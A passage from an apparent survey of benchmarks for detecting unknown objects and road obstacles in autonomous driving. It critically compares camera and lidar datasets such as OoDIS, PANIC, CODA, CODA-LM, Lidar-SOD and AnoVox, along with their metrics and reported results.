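Among the weakest methods, pixel AP and instance AP are only loosely related. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a pixel's features are from those of the known classes, has a pixel AP of 28.75 but the lowest instance AP. Simple softmax scores have a higher instance AP, 5.61, with a pixel AP of only 4.58. Pixel AP mostly reflects a few large objects. Nekrasov and colleagues calculated that a detector finding only the 25 largest of the 188 objects in this validation set would have a pixel AP of 69.03 and an instance AP of 13.82.

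Gasperini and colleagues also varied the scores while keeping the grouping fixed. On the older Lost and Found test images, U3HS had a Panoptic Quality of 0.10 with softmax uncertainty and 7.94 with the evidence-based version. *Prior2Former* similarly compares four scoring methods, all without outlier training and with the same clustering step, and their Panoptic Quality ranged only from 7.30 to 11.22. Clustering seems to limit Panoptic Quality to low values, and better scores alone didn't raise it much.

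The comparison on RoadObstacle21 shows the progress up to 2026 most clearly. Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 93.3 on that set, according to Rai and colleagues, and SAFe has 95.5, but their instance APs are 17.2 and 41.7. The two-point difference in pixel AP is unlikely to explain this gap, so most of the gain must come from how SAFe obtains and selects masks. Results on Lost and Found suggest the same. UGainS and SAFe have nearly equal pixel APs on the validation images after refinement by their respective SAM models (80.08 and 81.3), but SAFe's instance AP on the hidden test images is 5.5 points higher.

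Without SAM 3, SAFe does worse than RbA on these small obstacles, with a pixel AP of 60.4 against 75.61. Refinement with SAM 3 raised SAFe's AP to 81.3, but it also raised the FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. The FPR95 may have risen because SAM 3 sometimes includes a small obstacle in the "road" mask, which gives the obstacle the lowest score in the image. A method can therefore gain average precision while missing a few obstacles completely, and for a car those misses matter more than the average.

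Delić and colleagues tested the effect of SAM 3 only on pixel scores. Nobody has run SAFe's outlines with RbA's scores on OoDIS, or UGainS with SAFe's scores, so how much the outlines and the scores each contribute can only be estimated.

### Describing the unknown in words

Open-vocabulary detectors look for objects that match a text description. In 2024, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann tested such detectors on unusual street scenes, using an early version of OoDIS. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, the detectors, including Grounding DINO, clearly outperformed conventional methods such as VOS, which trains an ordinary box detector with artificial outliers, but still needed much improvement.

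Sodano and colleagues tested an open-vocabulary method on their own benchmark, PANIC, and it did poorly unless they named the categories it should look for. Someone searching a fleet's recordings for ladders can do that, but the unknown objects a car will meet on the road can't all be named in advance. Gasperini and colleagues give the example of unidentifiable pieces left on the road after a crash, which have no obvious name. Sodano and colleagues suggest having a detector outline the unknown object first and a model such as GPT-4V then identify it. They illustrate this with two pictures but did not measure how often the identification is right.

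### PANIC and categories of unknown objects

Unlike OoDIS, PANIC labels the category of each unknown object. The team drove at different times of day over more than a year and kept only images with at least one unknown object. The validation images contain categories that appear in Cityscapes only in unlabelled areas, such as dustbins, parking meters and monuments. The hidden test images contain things that never appear in the Cityscapes training images, such as forklifts, recumbent bicycles and electric scooters, so the test images should be harder.

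Sodano and colleagues define two tasks that involve separate objects. In open-set panoptic segmentation, a detector outlines each unknown object. In open-world panoptic segmentation, it must also group the objects into new categories and use these consistently across pictures. For two zebras and a lion, both tasks require three outlines. In the open-world task, the detector must also put the zebras in one category and the lion in another, and put the next zebra in the same category as the first two.

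The detector has no names for its categories, so the evaluation pairs each of them with the true category that it overlaps most. Two further measures describe the sorting:

- Homogeneity is the share of pixels in a predicted category that belong to its main true category.
- Completeness is the share of pixels in a true category that ended up in its main predicted category.

Either measure is easy to maximise alone. When Delić and colleagues used DBSCAN to sort the objects in the validation images, it put them all into one category, which gave a completeness of 100 and a homogeneity of 27. SAFe starts with one category per object and combines the most similar categories until no two are similar enough to merge. Its completeness was 74.6 and its homogeneity 97.7, so its categories were almost pure, but it often split one kind of object across several of them.

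Con2MAV, the method of Sodano and colleagues, stores an average description of every category, starts a new category when a pixel fits none of them, and updates the descriptions as more examples arrive. A car could do this while driving, whereas SAFe's merging starts from a collection of already detected objects.

The Panoptic Quality (PQ) on the hidden test images is:

| | Open-set PQ | Open-world PQ |
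|---|---|---|
| Con2MAV | 21.6 | 25.1 |
| Prior2Former | 52.9 | not reported |
| SAFe | 62.0 | 50.3 |

Con2MAV scores higher on the open-world task, even though that task also requires sorting unknown objects into categories. Open-world PQ gives every category the same weight, while open-set PQ groups all unknown objects together, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how hard the sorting is.

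A more serious problem is that the scores in the open-set column may not measure performance on unknown objects alone. Sodano and colleagues treat the known part of the picture as a single large region, and Delić and colleagues describe the score as covering both this region and the unknown objects. If the score is an average of the two, a detector that finds no unknown objects would still get nearly 50, because it would match the known region almost perfectly. Prior2Former's 52.9 would then correspond to a PQ of roughly 10 on the unknown objects, close to its 11.22 on Lost and Found, and SAFe's 62.0 to about 25. But Con2MAV's 21.6 is probably too low to be such an average, so the entries may not have been scored in the same way.

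The open-world scores are also puzzling, because SAFe has a PQ of 24.5 on the validation images and twice that on the supposedly harder test images. Publishing the PQ of the unknown objects alone would make both columns much easier to interpret.

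## What does CODA test, and how were its rare objects found?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the *CODA* dataset by searching existing recordings, whereas SOS and PANIC use newly recorded scenes. CODA has 1,500 camera images with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 categories, which Li and colleagues call corner cases. Every object happened to be there when a car with cameras drove past.

| Source | Recorded in | Images | Labelled objects | Categories |
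|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | a mid-sized German city | 309 | 399 | 6 |
| nuScenes | Singapore | 134 | 1,125 | 17 |
| ONCE | several Chinese cities | 1,057 | 4,413 | 32 |

### Risk and novelty

An object must be both risky and novel to count as a corner case. It is risky if it blocks a path the car could take or is about to block one, so trees and buildings beside the road don't qualify. It is novel if it belongs to none of the common classes or is an unusual example of one, such as an overturned truck.

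Li and colleagues took the common classes from SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset that labels only six: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. "Novel" is therefore much broader in CODA than "unknown" is in the tests based on Cityscapes. For example, when they scored detectors trained on BDD100K, a large American dataset with more classes, they counted predicted buses, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs as novel objects, although Cityscapes has classes for all four. More than 90% of CODA's labelled objects belong to novel classes. An overturned truck is also a corner case, but it isn't an anomaly in the usual sense because trucks are a known class.

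### Searching a million scenes

ONCE has about a million scenes, far too many to look through by hand. Li and colleagues therefore built a pipeline, COPG (corner-case proposal generation), that needs no labels for the recordings it searches, only a camera image and the matching lidar scan. It works in five steps:

1. It removes all lidar points at ground level, partly so that things like tin cans and small branches disappear with them.
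2. It groups the remaining points into clusters, ideally one for each object.
3. It projects the clusters onto the camera image and draws a box around each, leaving out clusters that have very few points or are more than 50 metres away.
4. It runs a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes and drops a box if more than 45% of its area is background, which includes road, pavement, buildings, fences, poles and vegetation.
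5. It runs an object detector trained on millions of similar scenes from a private dataset. If a box has an IoU above 0.25 with anything the detector recognises as a common class, the pipeline drops it.

The clustering step compares neighbouring laser points. Take two points at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the lidar, where *d*₁ is the larger, and let α be the angle between their beams. The line that joins the points meets the longer beam at an angle θ:

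tan θ = *d*₂ sin α / (*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos α)

Two points on the front of a box are almost equally far away, so θ is close to 90°. If one point is on the box and the other on a wall behind it, θ is small. The pipeline puts two points in the same cluster if θ is above 8°. With beams 0.2° apart, an object 20 metres away gets its own cluster only if the gap behind it is at least about half a metre. At 50 metres the gap has to be about 1.2 metres, so distant objects merge more easily with whatever is behind them.

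The pipeline discarded nearly 90% of the ONCE scenes. Annotators reviewed the remaining 100,000 or so and kept 1,057. They corrected the boxes and added corner cases that the pipeline had missed in the same images. They also assigned categories, with some help from CLIP, the model that Shoeb and colleagues used for text search. Two other annotators checked each person's work. Objects that nobody could identify went into a category called "misc".

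KITTI and nuScenes are much smaller, so the team skipped the automatic search there and started from uncommon objects that the original labellers had already marked. These labels also provided a test of the pipeline. In the KITTI images, it found 45% of the large corner cases and 24% of the medium-sized ones at a required IoU of 0.5, and 64% and 40% at a looser 0.3. This is much better than the detectors Li and colleagues compared it with, but the pipeline still misses many objects entirely. Li and colleagues conclude from the 1,057 scenes, 0.1% of ONCE, that corner cases are rare. The true share could easily be twice as high and still be rare.

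### Why CODA uses recall

CODA labels only objects that meet both criteria. A car driving normally has no label, and neither does a dustbin well away from the road. This makes average precision a poor measure. If a detector draws perfect boxes around all 12 objects in a picture but only four are labelled, the other eight boxes count as false alarms and its precision is only a third.

Li and colleagues therefore use average recall (AR), which the OoDIS box ranking also includes. The detector in the example gets 100, because the eight extra boxes don't count against it. The main score counts any box on a corner case, whatever class the detector gives it, because detecting an obstacle matters more than naming it.

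The drawback of AR is that a detector can raise its score by drawing more boxes. RetinaNet, which scores densely spaced boxes all over the picture, has an AR of 11.9, against 8.3 for Cascade R-CNN, which refines a smaller number of candidates. But RetinaNet draws 86 boxes per picture on average and Cascade R-CNN only 21. With ten boxes per picture (AR10), they score about the same, at 5.4 and 5.5. AR10 isn't quite fair either, because in a busy street the ten most confident boxes probably go to ordinary cars that CODA doesn't label. Neither score measures how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

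### The first results

Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K and the Waymo dataset. The table shows AR for some of them. "Own test" is the score on ordinary pictures from the dataset the detector was trained on.

| Detector | Trained on | Own test | CODA, all corner cases | Same, IoU of 0.5 only | Common classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
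| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 28.7 | – |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 27.2 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 23.9 | – |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

The best result is 12.8, and Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M drops from 51.6 to 8.3. Most of this drop is unsurprising, because a detector trained on SODA10M has no class for a cone or a barrier and so learns to treat both as background. BDD100K labels more classes than the other two datasets, and detectors trained on it do best on the novel objects.

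ORE is the only detector in the table built to find unknown objects. During training, it labels regions that look like objects but match no known one as "unknown", and it then uses an energy function to separate known from unknown. It is based on Faster R-CNN and raises the AR on all corner cases from 6.8 to 8.3, but it lowers the AR on common classes from 23.9 to 18.5 and finds only 3.4% of the novel objects. Even these results may be too favourable because, according to the appendix, Li and colleagues fitted the energy function on the SODA10M validation set and the whole of CODA, the same data they then used for the test.

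Adapting detectors with one labelled example of each of the 34 categories didn't help either. The better of two adaptation methods reached an AR of 4.5 when detections of any category counted.

### How much the selection lowers the scores

The last step of the pipeline removes objects that a Cascade R-CNN detector already recognises. One of the detectors that Li and colleagues then tested was of the same type. Removing the objects that a detector recognises tends to lower scores on CODA, whatever kinds of object remain.

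The scores fit this suspicion. The best detector has an AR of 10.2 on the ONCE images, where the pipeline chose the scenes, and 12.8 on CODA as a whole. Since ONCE supplies 74% of the objects, the detector's AR on the KITTI and nuScenes objects must be about 20. The same calculation for Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M gives about 16 on KITTI and nuScenes, against 5.6 on ONCE. Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that their pipeline finds especially hard cases. That's true in a sense, but the pipeline defines "hard" partly as "missed by a detector". The mix of categories also differs a lot between the three sources, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

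Two facts limit this problem. With its final settings, the pipeline produces only 1,522 boxes in the ONCE images, which have 4,413 labelled objects. Annotators therefore added at least 2,891 of those objects, about two thirds, by hand, and no detector screened them individually. The recognition step also seems to remove fairly little. When Li and colleagues raised its IoU limit from 0.25 to 0.50, the pipeline produced only 138 more boxes. However, they ran this experiment on scenes that the pipeline had already selected, which left out scenes where the detector recognised every candidate.

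The objection therefore matters most for unusual examples of common classes, such as odd-looking cars, because the search favoured the ones that a detector misses. For novel objects, the narrow class lists are enough to explain the low scores. Li and colleagues could test this by marking which labelled objects the pipeline found and scoring them separately from those added by hand.

### What the search could not find

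The background step may have a larger effect than the detector step. When Li and colleagues raised the maximum share of background in a box from 45% to 75%, the pipeline produced 2,315 boxes instead of 1,522. A thin object, such as a plank lying diagonally across the road, can be dropped because most of its box is road.

Worse, the pipeline also drops a mattress if the segmentation model mistakes it for road. The recognition step does something similar with an animal that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian. Anomaly detectors exist to catch such confident mistakes, but the search tends to leave them out.

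Ground removal and the minimum cluster size make low and small objects harder to find. Flat and thin objects also gave the worst results on SOS, so CODA probably has too few of the objects that are hardest for image detectors. The 50-metre limit alone made little difference in the selected scenes, since raising it to 100 metres added only 26 boxes. Distant objects may return too few laser points to form a cluster. The KITTI part contains no small corner cases by the COCO dataset's definition of less than 32 by 32 pixels.

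A scene in which the only hazard was a small box 60 metres away had almost no chance of getting into CODA. A car at 50 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, so at that speed the dataset mainly leaves out early warnings. On a motorway, it leaves out hazards at the distances where the driver would have to react. Annotators did add some small objects to scenes that the pipeline had chosen for another reason. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K found 4.1% of the small objects in CODA, against 21.0% of those above 96 by 96 pixels.

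### Are cones and barriers unknown?

Cones, barriers and other traffic equipment make up most of CODA's corner cases, because they are common and often stand in long rows. Nekrasov and colleagues describe CODA's objects as "near" ones that a car meets comparatively often, and those in OoDIS as remote from normal street scenes.

That seems right, because a cone without a label still appears in the training pictures, and the detector learned to ignore it. To find cones later, the detector has to unlearn this, which is a different problem from reacting to something it never encountered. Other datasets do label cones. For example, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model from the team behind the Qwen models, was trained on nuScenes, which labels both traffic cones and barriers. A cone in CODA is a known object for a detector trained on all the nuScenes classes.

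Tests differ on whether to include cones among the objects to find. ISSU and AsRO both do, and a car that can't detect a cone is dangerous whatever researchers call the object. But a low score on CODA shows that a detector with a short class list misses common road equipment, and a longer class list would fix much of that. The score is weaker evidence of how well the detector finds a sheep or a fallen ladder.

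CODA's labels partly solve this problem because they include each object's category, so researchers can leave out the cones and barriers and score the rest. But some categories have only a handful of examples, so a separate score for a category such as dogs would mean very little.

Still, unlike most of the other tests, CODA contains objects that nobody chose with an experiment in mind. Makers of staged tests tend to choose things that are easy to carry and safe to approach, such as boxes, balls and umbrellas, and the photographs in RoadAnomaly21 are on the web because somebody found them worth showing. CODA shows objects where their owners left or lost them, from the angle of a car's camera, and 9% of its scenes are at night. It also gives a rough picture of which hazards outside the usual classes appear on city streets, mainly roadworks.

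### The 2022 extension

Li and colleagues soon enlarged the dataset. According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, the extension, CODA2022, has 9,768 images from ONCE and SODA10M, including the original 1,057 from ONCE. It contains 80,180 labelled objects in 43 categories. The annotators labelled every object in the seven common categories, which now include buses, but still labelled novel objects only if they blocked or might block the road.

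Half of the images form a validation set with 29 of the 43 categories, and the other half form a test set with all 43. The 14 additional categories simulate the new kinds of object that a car meets after its release. The organisers kept the test labels private until February 2024, when they published them on the project's website, CODA (2021).

A 2022 competition scored entries by the sum of four measures, each with a maximum of 1: recall on corner cases, recall on all labelled objects, average precision on all labelled objects, and average precision on the common classes. *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team from the Chinese delivery company Meituan won with 3.09 out of 4 and a corner-case recall of 0.80. That recall is 80 on the scale of the original results, where the best was 12.8 a few months earlier.

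Most of the improvement came from training on CODA's labelled validation set, which the organisers allowed. The winners' best detector without those labels scored 2.40 on the test set, and retraining with them raised the score to 3.07. Adding millions of unlabelled images raised it by only another 0.02. The scores pool all 43 categories, so they do not show how the detector did on the 14 that were new to it.

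The version without CODA labels is more relevant to unknown objects. Zhao and colleagues combined an ordinary detector for the common classes with OpenDet, which estimates how likely an object is to be unknown. OpenDet alone produced many false alarms, so they used ONCE's lidar data to discard unreliable boxes and retrained on the rest. This raised the validation score, a sum of four measures, from 2.07 to 2.33. They gained another 0.13, half as much, by renaming every predicted tram as a bus, because the vehicles SODA10M labels as trams are labelled as buses in CODA.

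The four measures include average precision, which brings back a problem that Li and colleagues had avoided by using recall. A detector that correctly finds a bollard on the pavement loses precision because the annotators didn't label it. Training on CODA's labels teaches a detector which objects the annotators tended to mark, and this probably explains part of the gain.

### A hundred labelled images

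Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used far fewer CODA labels. Their detector, MENOL, learned from 5,000 labelled SODA10M images and 100 from CODA. It relies on geometry as well as colour, because a strange object may not resemble anything in the training images but still stick out from the road. A pretrained model converts each training image into a depth map and a map of the directions that surfaces face. A second model, trained on 1.3 million image-text pairs, then looks for "all objects" in these maps, and its boxes serve as extra labels for the final detector.

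| | Recall, corner cases | Recall, all objects | AP, all objects | AP, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, an earlier detector that also uses geometry | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.564 | 0.340 |
| MENOL, colour only | 0.557 | 0.571 | 0.446 | 0.333 |
| MENOL | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.711 |
| 2022 winner (on the test set) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The first three rows are results on the validation set. Geometry improved corner-case recall by 0.21, and it more than doubled the average precision on common classes, which is harder to explain.

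Xiao and colleagues also report that MENOL beats ORE by 71.3 points (0.766 against 0.053), but that comparison is probably invalid. Their values for ORE (0.053 and 0.192) and Faster R-CNN (0.040 and 0.233) are identical to those Li and colleagues published for the ONCE part of the original dataset. Li and colleagues reported the second value in each pair as recall on common classes, but Xiao and colleagues list it as recall on all objects. They seem to have copied results from a different set of images and put some of them under the wrong heading. Their comparison with GOOD, which they modified for their experiments, is more useful.

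MENOL's final detector had also been pretrained on Objects365, a collection of 1.7 million everyday images whose 365 categories include traffic cones and dustbins. Its recall of 0.77 after training on 100 CODA images is encouraging for a developer who wants a car to avoid such objects, but, as in the competition, the detector had been trained on labelled examples of many of the things it was supposed to discover.

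Members of the Meituan team later extended their method into a loop in which the ordinary detector and the open-set detector improve each other's training labels. They reported a new best result on CODA in *Loop Mining Large-Scale Unlabeled Data for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao et al., 2024). *VL-SAM-V2* (2025), a method that finds and names objects without a fixed list of categories, uses CODA pictures with outlined sacks and cranes as illustrations. Most newer scores on CODA are for written descriptions instead of boxes.

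### Describing corner cases in words

CODA-LM turns the extension into a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, set three tasks for its 9,768 images:

- General perception: describe everything in the scene that affects the car, and explain why.
- Regional perception: describe one corner case that a red rectangle marks in the picture.
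- Driving suggestions: advise the car what to do.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. GPT-4 compares a model's text with the reference, without access to the picture, and gives it 1 to 10 points, which Chen and colleagues multiply by ten. For general perception, GPT-4 is instructed to penalise any object the model mentions that is not in the reference.

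They chose a judge that reads only text because it agreed more often with people on which of two answers was better, in 84% to 90% of cases depending on the task. GPT-4V with the picture and the reference reached 80% to 88%. Each task had 49 comparisons, so the difference is one to three cases. The reference clearly helped, since GPT-4V with only the picture agreed with people in 69% to 76% of cases.

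| | General | Regional | Suggestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro (tested 2024) | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4V (tested 2024) | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| CODA-VLM (tested 2024) | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (tested 2026) | 45.4 | 69.2 | 60.8 | 58.5 |
| UniVLT (tested 2026) | 51.8 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| RoboTron-Drive (tested 2026) | 51.5 | 76.6 | 56.8 | 61.6 |

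Chen and colleagues trained their own model, CODA-VLM, on 9,268 CODA-LM images and tested it on the remaining 500. The 2026 results come from *Towards Safe Mobility*, whose own model is UniVLT. UniVLT was also trained on CODA-LM, and RoboTron-Drive's developers enlarged their CODA training data from 37,000 to 184,000 examples. Qwen3-VL, a general model, gave the best driving suggestions of the ten models in the 2026 comparison.

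The table suggests that scores hardly rose in two years, but models may still have improved. People corrected the judge's scores in 2024, and the later test may have used a different version of GPT-4. The 2026 comparison also covers only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and no large commercial ones. An entry to a 2024 competition had already scored higher than all the models in that comparison. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the competition, which had 116 submissions, scored 13.36% above CODA-VLM, which works out at about 72.

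The regional task comes closest to testing whether a model recognises a rare object, and cones are easy here too. Seven of the 11 models that Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-4V and CODA-VLM, got their highest regional score on cones. But the red rectangle marks the object's position, so the task does not test detection, where the early detectors failed. When GPT-4V received the position as coordinates instead of a rectangle, its score fell from 56.3 to 12.9. In general perception, the model has to find the objects itself, but it answers in text, so it can mention "a barrier on the right" without locating it precisely enough for a car to steer around it.

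CODA is now also used to train models. *AppleVLM* (2026), an end-to-end driving model, uses CODA-LM to learn about corner cases, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* includes CODA-LM's training images among 24 public driving datasets. CODA2022 labels the same images with boxes. Before scoring such a model on those boxes, a tester would have to remove every image the model was trained on, but for many models the developers don't publish a list of these images.

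## Why is there so little lidar data with real unknown objects?

CODA's original images all come with lidar scans, but the annotators drew their boxes on the images, and a box around a ladder also includes lidar points on the road behind it. Scoring a lidar detector point by point requires a label for every point, which these boxes can't provide. A useful test also needs objects that were absent from the detector's training scans, a sensor like those on current cars, and a public release. No dataset met all four conditions before STU appeared in 2025.

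### Sixteen beams

Lidar-SOD, one of the four datasets in the video consistency test, came closest to a public lidar test of road obstacles. Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues (2020) recorded it for *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation*, using an electric car with a camera and a 16-beam lidar. The obstacles include stones, bricks, plastic objects and dogs, none longer than about 53 cm, the diameter of a car wheel. The 15 sequences contain 2,927 labelled images.

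The 16 beams cover 30 degrees, so neighbouring beams are two degrees apart, or 1.75 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres. If the lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road, the lowest beam to reach 50 metres is more than 90 cm above the ground there. As the car approaches a stone 15 cm high, one beam hits the stone between about 34 and 31 metres, and no beam hits it again until 21 metres. Singh and colleagues say that their setup can detect a 15 cm obstacle from about 50 metres. On a flat road, that detection would have to come mainly from the camera.

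They knew that the lidar could miss small objects entirely, so they used it only to give hints to a camera detector and carried the hints over from earlier frames. With one of their two networks, the camera alone found 39% of the obstacles, adding lidar hints raised this to 50%, and carrying the hints over raised it to 60%. Sparse lidar helps a camera, but these figures don't measure how well lidar detects obstacles on its own.

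Lidar-SOD has other problems as an anomaly test. Its training images label small obstacles as a class of their own, so a detector trained on them as intended has already learned to find such obstacles. The labels are outlines on the images, so transferring them to lidar points requires very exact alignment of the two sensors. Singh and colleagues found that a standard alignment method visibly misplaced the points at long range. Testing on the images instead is also difficult. Chan and colleagues found that camera detectors mostly missed the obstacles, which are barely visible in the dim or blurred pictures.

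### How many points an object returns

Newer sensors are much denser. The lidar on STU's car, Ouster's OS1-128, has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically, so they are 0.35 degrees apart. According to Ouster's datasheet, each beam can be set to take 512, 1,024 or 2,048 measurements per turn, which gives a horizontal spacing of 0.70, 0.35 or 0.18 degrees. The rural road dataset in *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps* (2022) uses the same model with a horizontal spacing of 0.35 degrees.

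For a cube of width *s* at distance *d*, seen straight on, the number of points is roughly:

angle = 2 · arctan(*s* / 2*d*)

points = (angle / vertical step) × (angle / horizontal step)

A cube half a metre wide gives these averages:

| Distance | Angle | Beams that hit it, 16-beam lidar | Points, 128 beams, 0.35° horizontal step | Points, 128 beams, 0.18° horizontal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.9° | 1.4 | 66 | 132 |
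| 25 m | 1.1° | 0.6 | 11 | 21 |
| 50 m | 0.6° | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |

Nekrasov and colleagues do not state which lidar setting they used for STU, but their figures suggest it was the finest one. They report that 36.9% of points are normal, and each validation scan has about 99,000 scored points. If those 99,000 are 36.9% of all measurements, a scan has about 268,000 measurements, close to the 262,144 that 128 beams take with 2,048 steps.

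Even so, the number of points falls with the square of the distance. At 27 metres, roughly the stopping distance of a car at 50 km/h, the cube returns nine points with the coarser step and 18 with the finer one. Nine points could come from a box, a dog or a low bush. Flat objects are even harder to detect. A plank 4 cm thick at 25 metres is much thinner than the 15 cm gap between beams, so the beams usually miss its front edge. If an object returns no points, a detector can't find it and an annotator can't label it.

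### Recordings that stayed inside a company

The largest collection of real unknown objects in lidar data comes from *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. Its main dataset, TOR4D, has 6,500 drives through North American cities, each with 250 scans. It labels only vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road, and everything else counts as unknown. For testing, the researchers marked 5,702 individual unknown objects in the validation drives and 10,127 in the test drives. A second dataset, Rare4D, adds 289 unusual objects such as forklifts, tractors and horses.

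The labels cover only things that someone could remove, so a flag attached to a building has none. As in CODA, correct detections of unlabelled objects would therefore count as false alarms, so Wong and colleagues introduced Unknown Quality (UQ), which ignores false alarms:

UQ = mean IoU of the matched objects × (matched objects / labelled objects)

The OSIS detector uses learned embeddings to group lidar points that fit no known class, as U3HS later did with pixels. With matches requiring an IoU above 0.5, its UQ was 66.0 on the unknown objects in TOR4D and 62.5 on the rare objects in Rare4D.

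Surprisingly, horses and forklifts were almost as easy as everyday unlabelled objects. This may be partly because OSIS trained on 5,000 drives in which everything outside the four classes served as an example of "unknown", so it had seen a large variety of such objects, probably including some forklifts. UQ also doesn't reflect how many nonexistent objects the detector reported. Outsiders can't investigate either point because both datasets are proprietary.

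### Objects without a label in the training scans

Researchers without lidar data containing real unknown objects often take an ordinary labelled dataset and withhold some of its classes. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) treats barriers, construction vehicles, traffic cones and trailers as unknown in nuScenes, and the class "other-vehicle" as unknown in SemanticKITTI. This requires no new labelling, because the existing labels cover every point. However, the withheld objects usually remain in the training scans, unlabelled, as cones do in the training data of many detectors tested on CODA.

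Training on one dataset and testing on another avoids some of the overlap. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) trains on SemanticKITTI and tests on KITTI-360, whose longer class list adds gates, walls, tunnels, bridges and rail tracks. Cars do need to handle tunnels, but a tunnel is a poor substitute for an unexpected object such as a ladder on the road. The two datasets also share many unknown classes. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) had to exclude ten of them, including bicycles, poles, traffic signs and "other-object", to test on unseen classes.

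"Other-object" is SemanticKITTI's class for miscellaneous things such as benches, bins and advertising posts, and most methods ignore it in training. Nekrasov and colleagues noticed that detectors react strongly to objects that appeared in training without supervision. A detector can therefore do well on a withheld class because it learned to recognise these unsupervised objects, and still fail on objects that were absent from training.

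### A simulator can guarantee that an object is new

In *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) argue that a large collection of unlabelled real drives is bound to contain some anomalies, so only a simulator can guarantee a training set without any. They therefore built their test in CARLA, the simulator behind CARLA-WildLife, and generated 1,228 drives of 20 seconds each with lidar and camera data. The 178 types of unknown object range from apes and old televisions to a hot-air balloon. Some drives instead test unusual behaviour, such as a car ahead braking suddenly.

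In its usual tests, where the training scans contain unknown objects, the lidar method REAL reached a pixel-style average precision of 10.0 and an AuROC of 77.5 (guessing would give 50). After training on AnoVox scans that contained no unknown objects, it got 0.14 and 43.3. In one scene it gave a cow the same uncertainty as the ground and classified most of the cow as a car.

This fits the suspicion about withheld classes, but other factors may have affected the comparison. The AnoVox training set had only 2,975 scans, and the evaluation divides the scene into half-metre cubes, which lowers the average precision. A camera detector, RbA, also did badly, with an AuROC of 57.3. Training REAL on the same simulated drives with and without a few unlabelled animals would show how much the animals matter.

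AnoVox's cubes are also a weakness. Each one can hold only one class, so a small object can disappear from the labels when most of its cube is road. The team also acknowledges the gap between simulated and real sensors. A detector that works on CARLA's laser points, which come off perfectly known surfaces, may not work on a wet road at night.

### Finding, staging and labelling real objects

Real debris is rare on any single drive. *Panoptic-CUDAL Technical Report* (Tseng, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2025) describes about 25 minutes of recording in a small Australian town with the same type of lidar as STU. The four minutes kept for validation contain no bicycles or motorcycles, so they were very unlikely to capture something like a lost ladder. STU's team drove for several hours and got two usable sequences with objects that were already on the road.

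Searching existing recordings is the obvious alternative. In 2022, the year CODA appeared, Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, tried it on Waymo's public dataset by combining both sensors:

1. A segmentation model marks the road in the camera image, and the system transfers the result to the lidar scan.
2. The system groups the points that stand on the road into clusters of at least 30 points.
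3. It drops a cluster if a lidar detector for known classes puts a box around at least half of its points.
4. It cuts the remaining clusters out of the camera image, and CLIP compares each with 16 normal categories, such as car, tree and pole. If even the best match gets a probability below 0.25, the cluster is an anomaly.

The system found a dumpster on the road. It also reported parts of a tree whose branches hung over the road, and it missed a large box because CLIP classified it as a truck. CLIP's classification sometimes changed from one frame to the next. The list of normal categories came from the objects an ordinary detector found most often in Waymo's images. It includes handbags, backpacks and umbrellas, so a backpack lying in the road would probably count as normal.

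Waymo's labels cover only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, so Bogdoll and colleagues could show examples but not calculate how many anomalies the system missed. It must have missed many because of the 30-point minimum. On a 128-beam lidar with the coarser step, the half-metre cube returns fewer than 30 points beyond about 15 metres.

Placing objects on the road solves the problem of rarity but endangers other drivers. STU's crew needed two lookouts besides the driver and the person who placed the objects, and had to clear the road whenever a vehicle approached. Teams therefore stage their scenes on quiet, slow roads. They can't responsibly stage debris on a busy motorway, where there is the least time to react.

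Annotators then have to label the points. Tseng and colleagues had two annotators assign classes and two others mark individual objects, before both pairs checked the result. Labeling STU took about six hours per scene, or about 420 hours for all 70 scenes. Small mistakes matter much more here than in an ordinary lidar dataset, because an average validation scan has only 45 anomalous points. Suppose the annotators wrongly mark another strange object, also of 45 points, as normal. A detector that flags both that object and the 45 labeled points then has a precision of only 50% in that scan.

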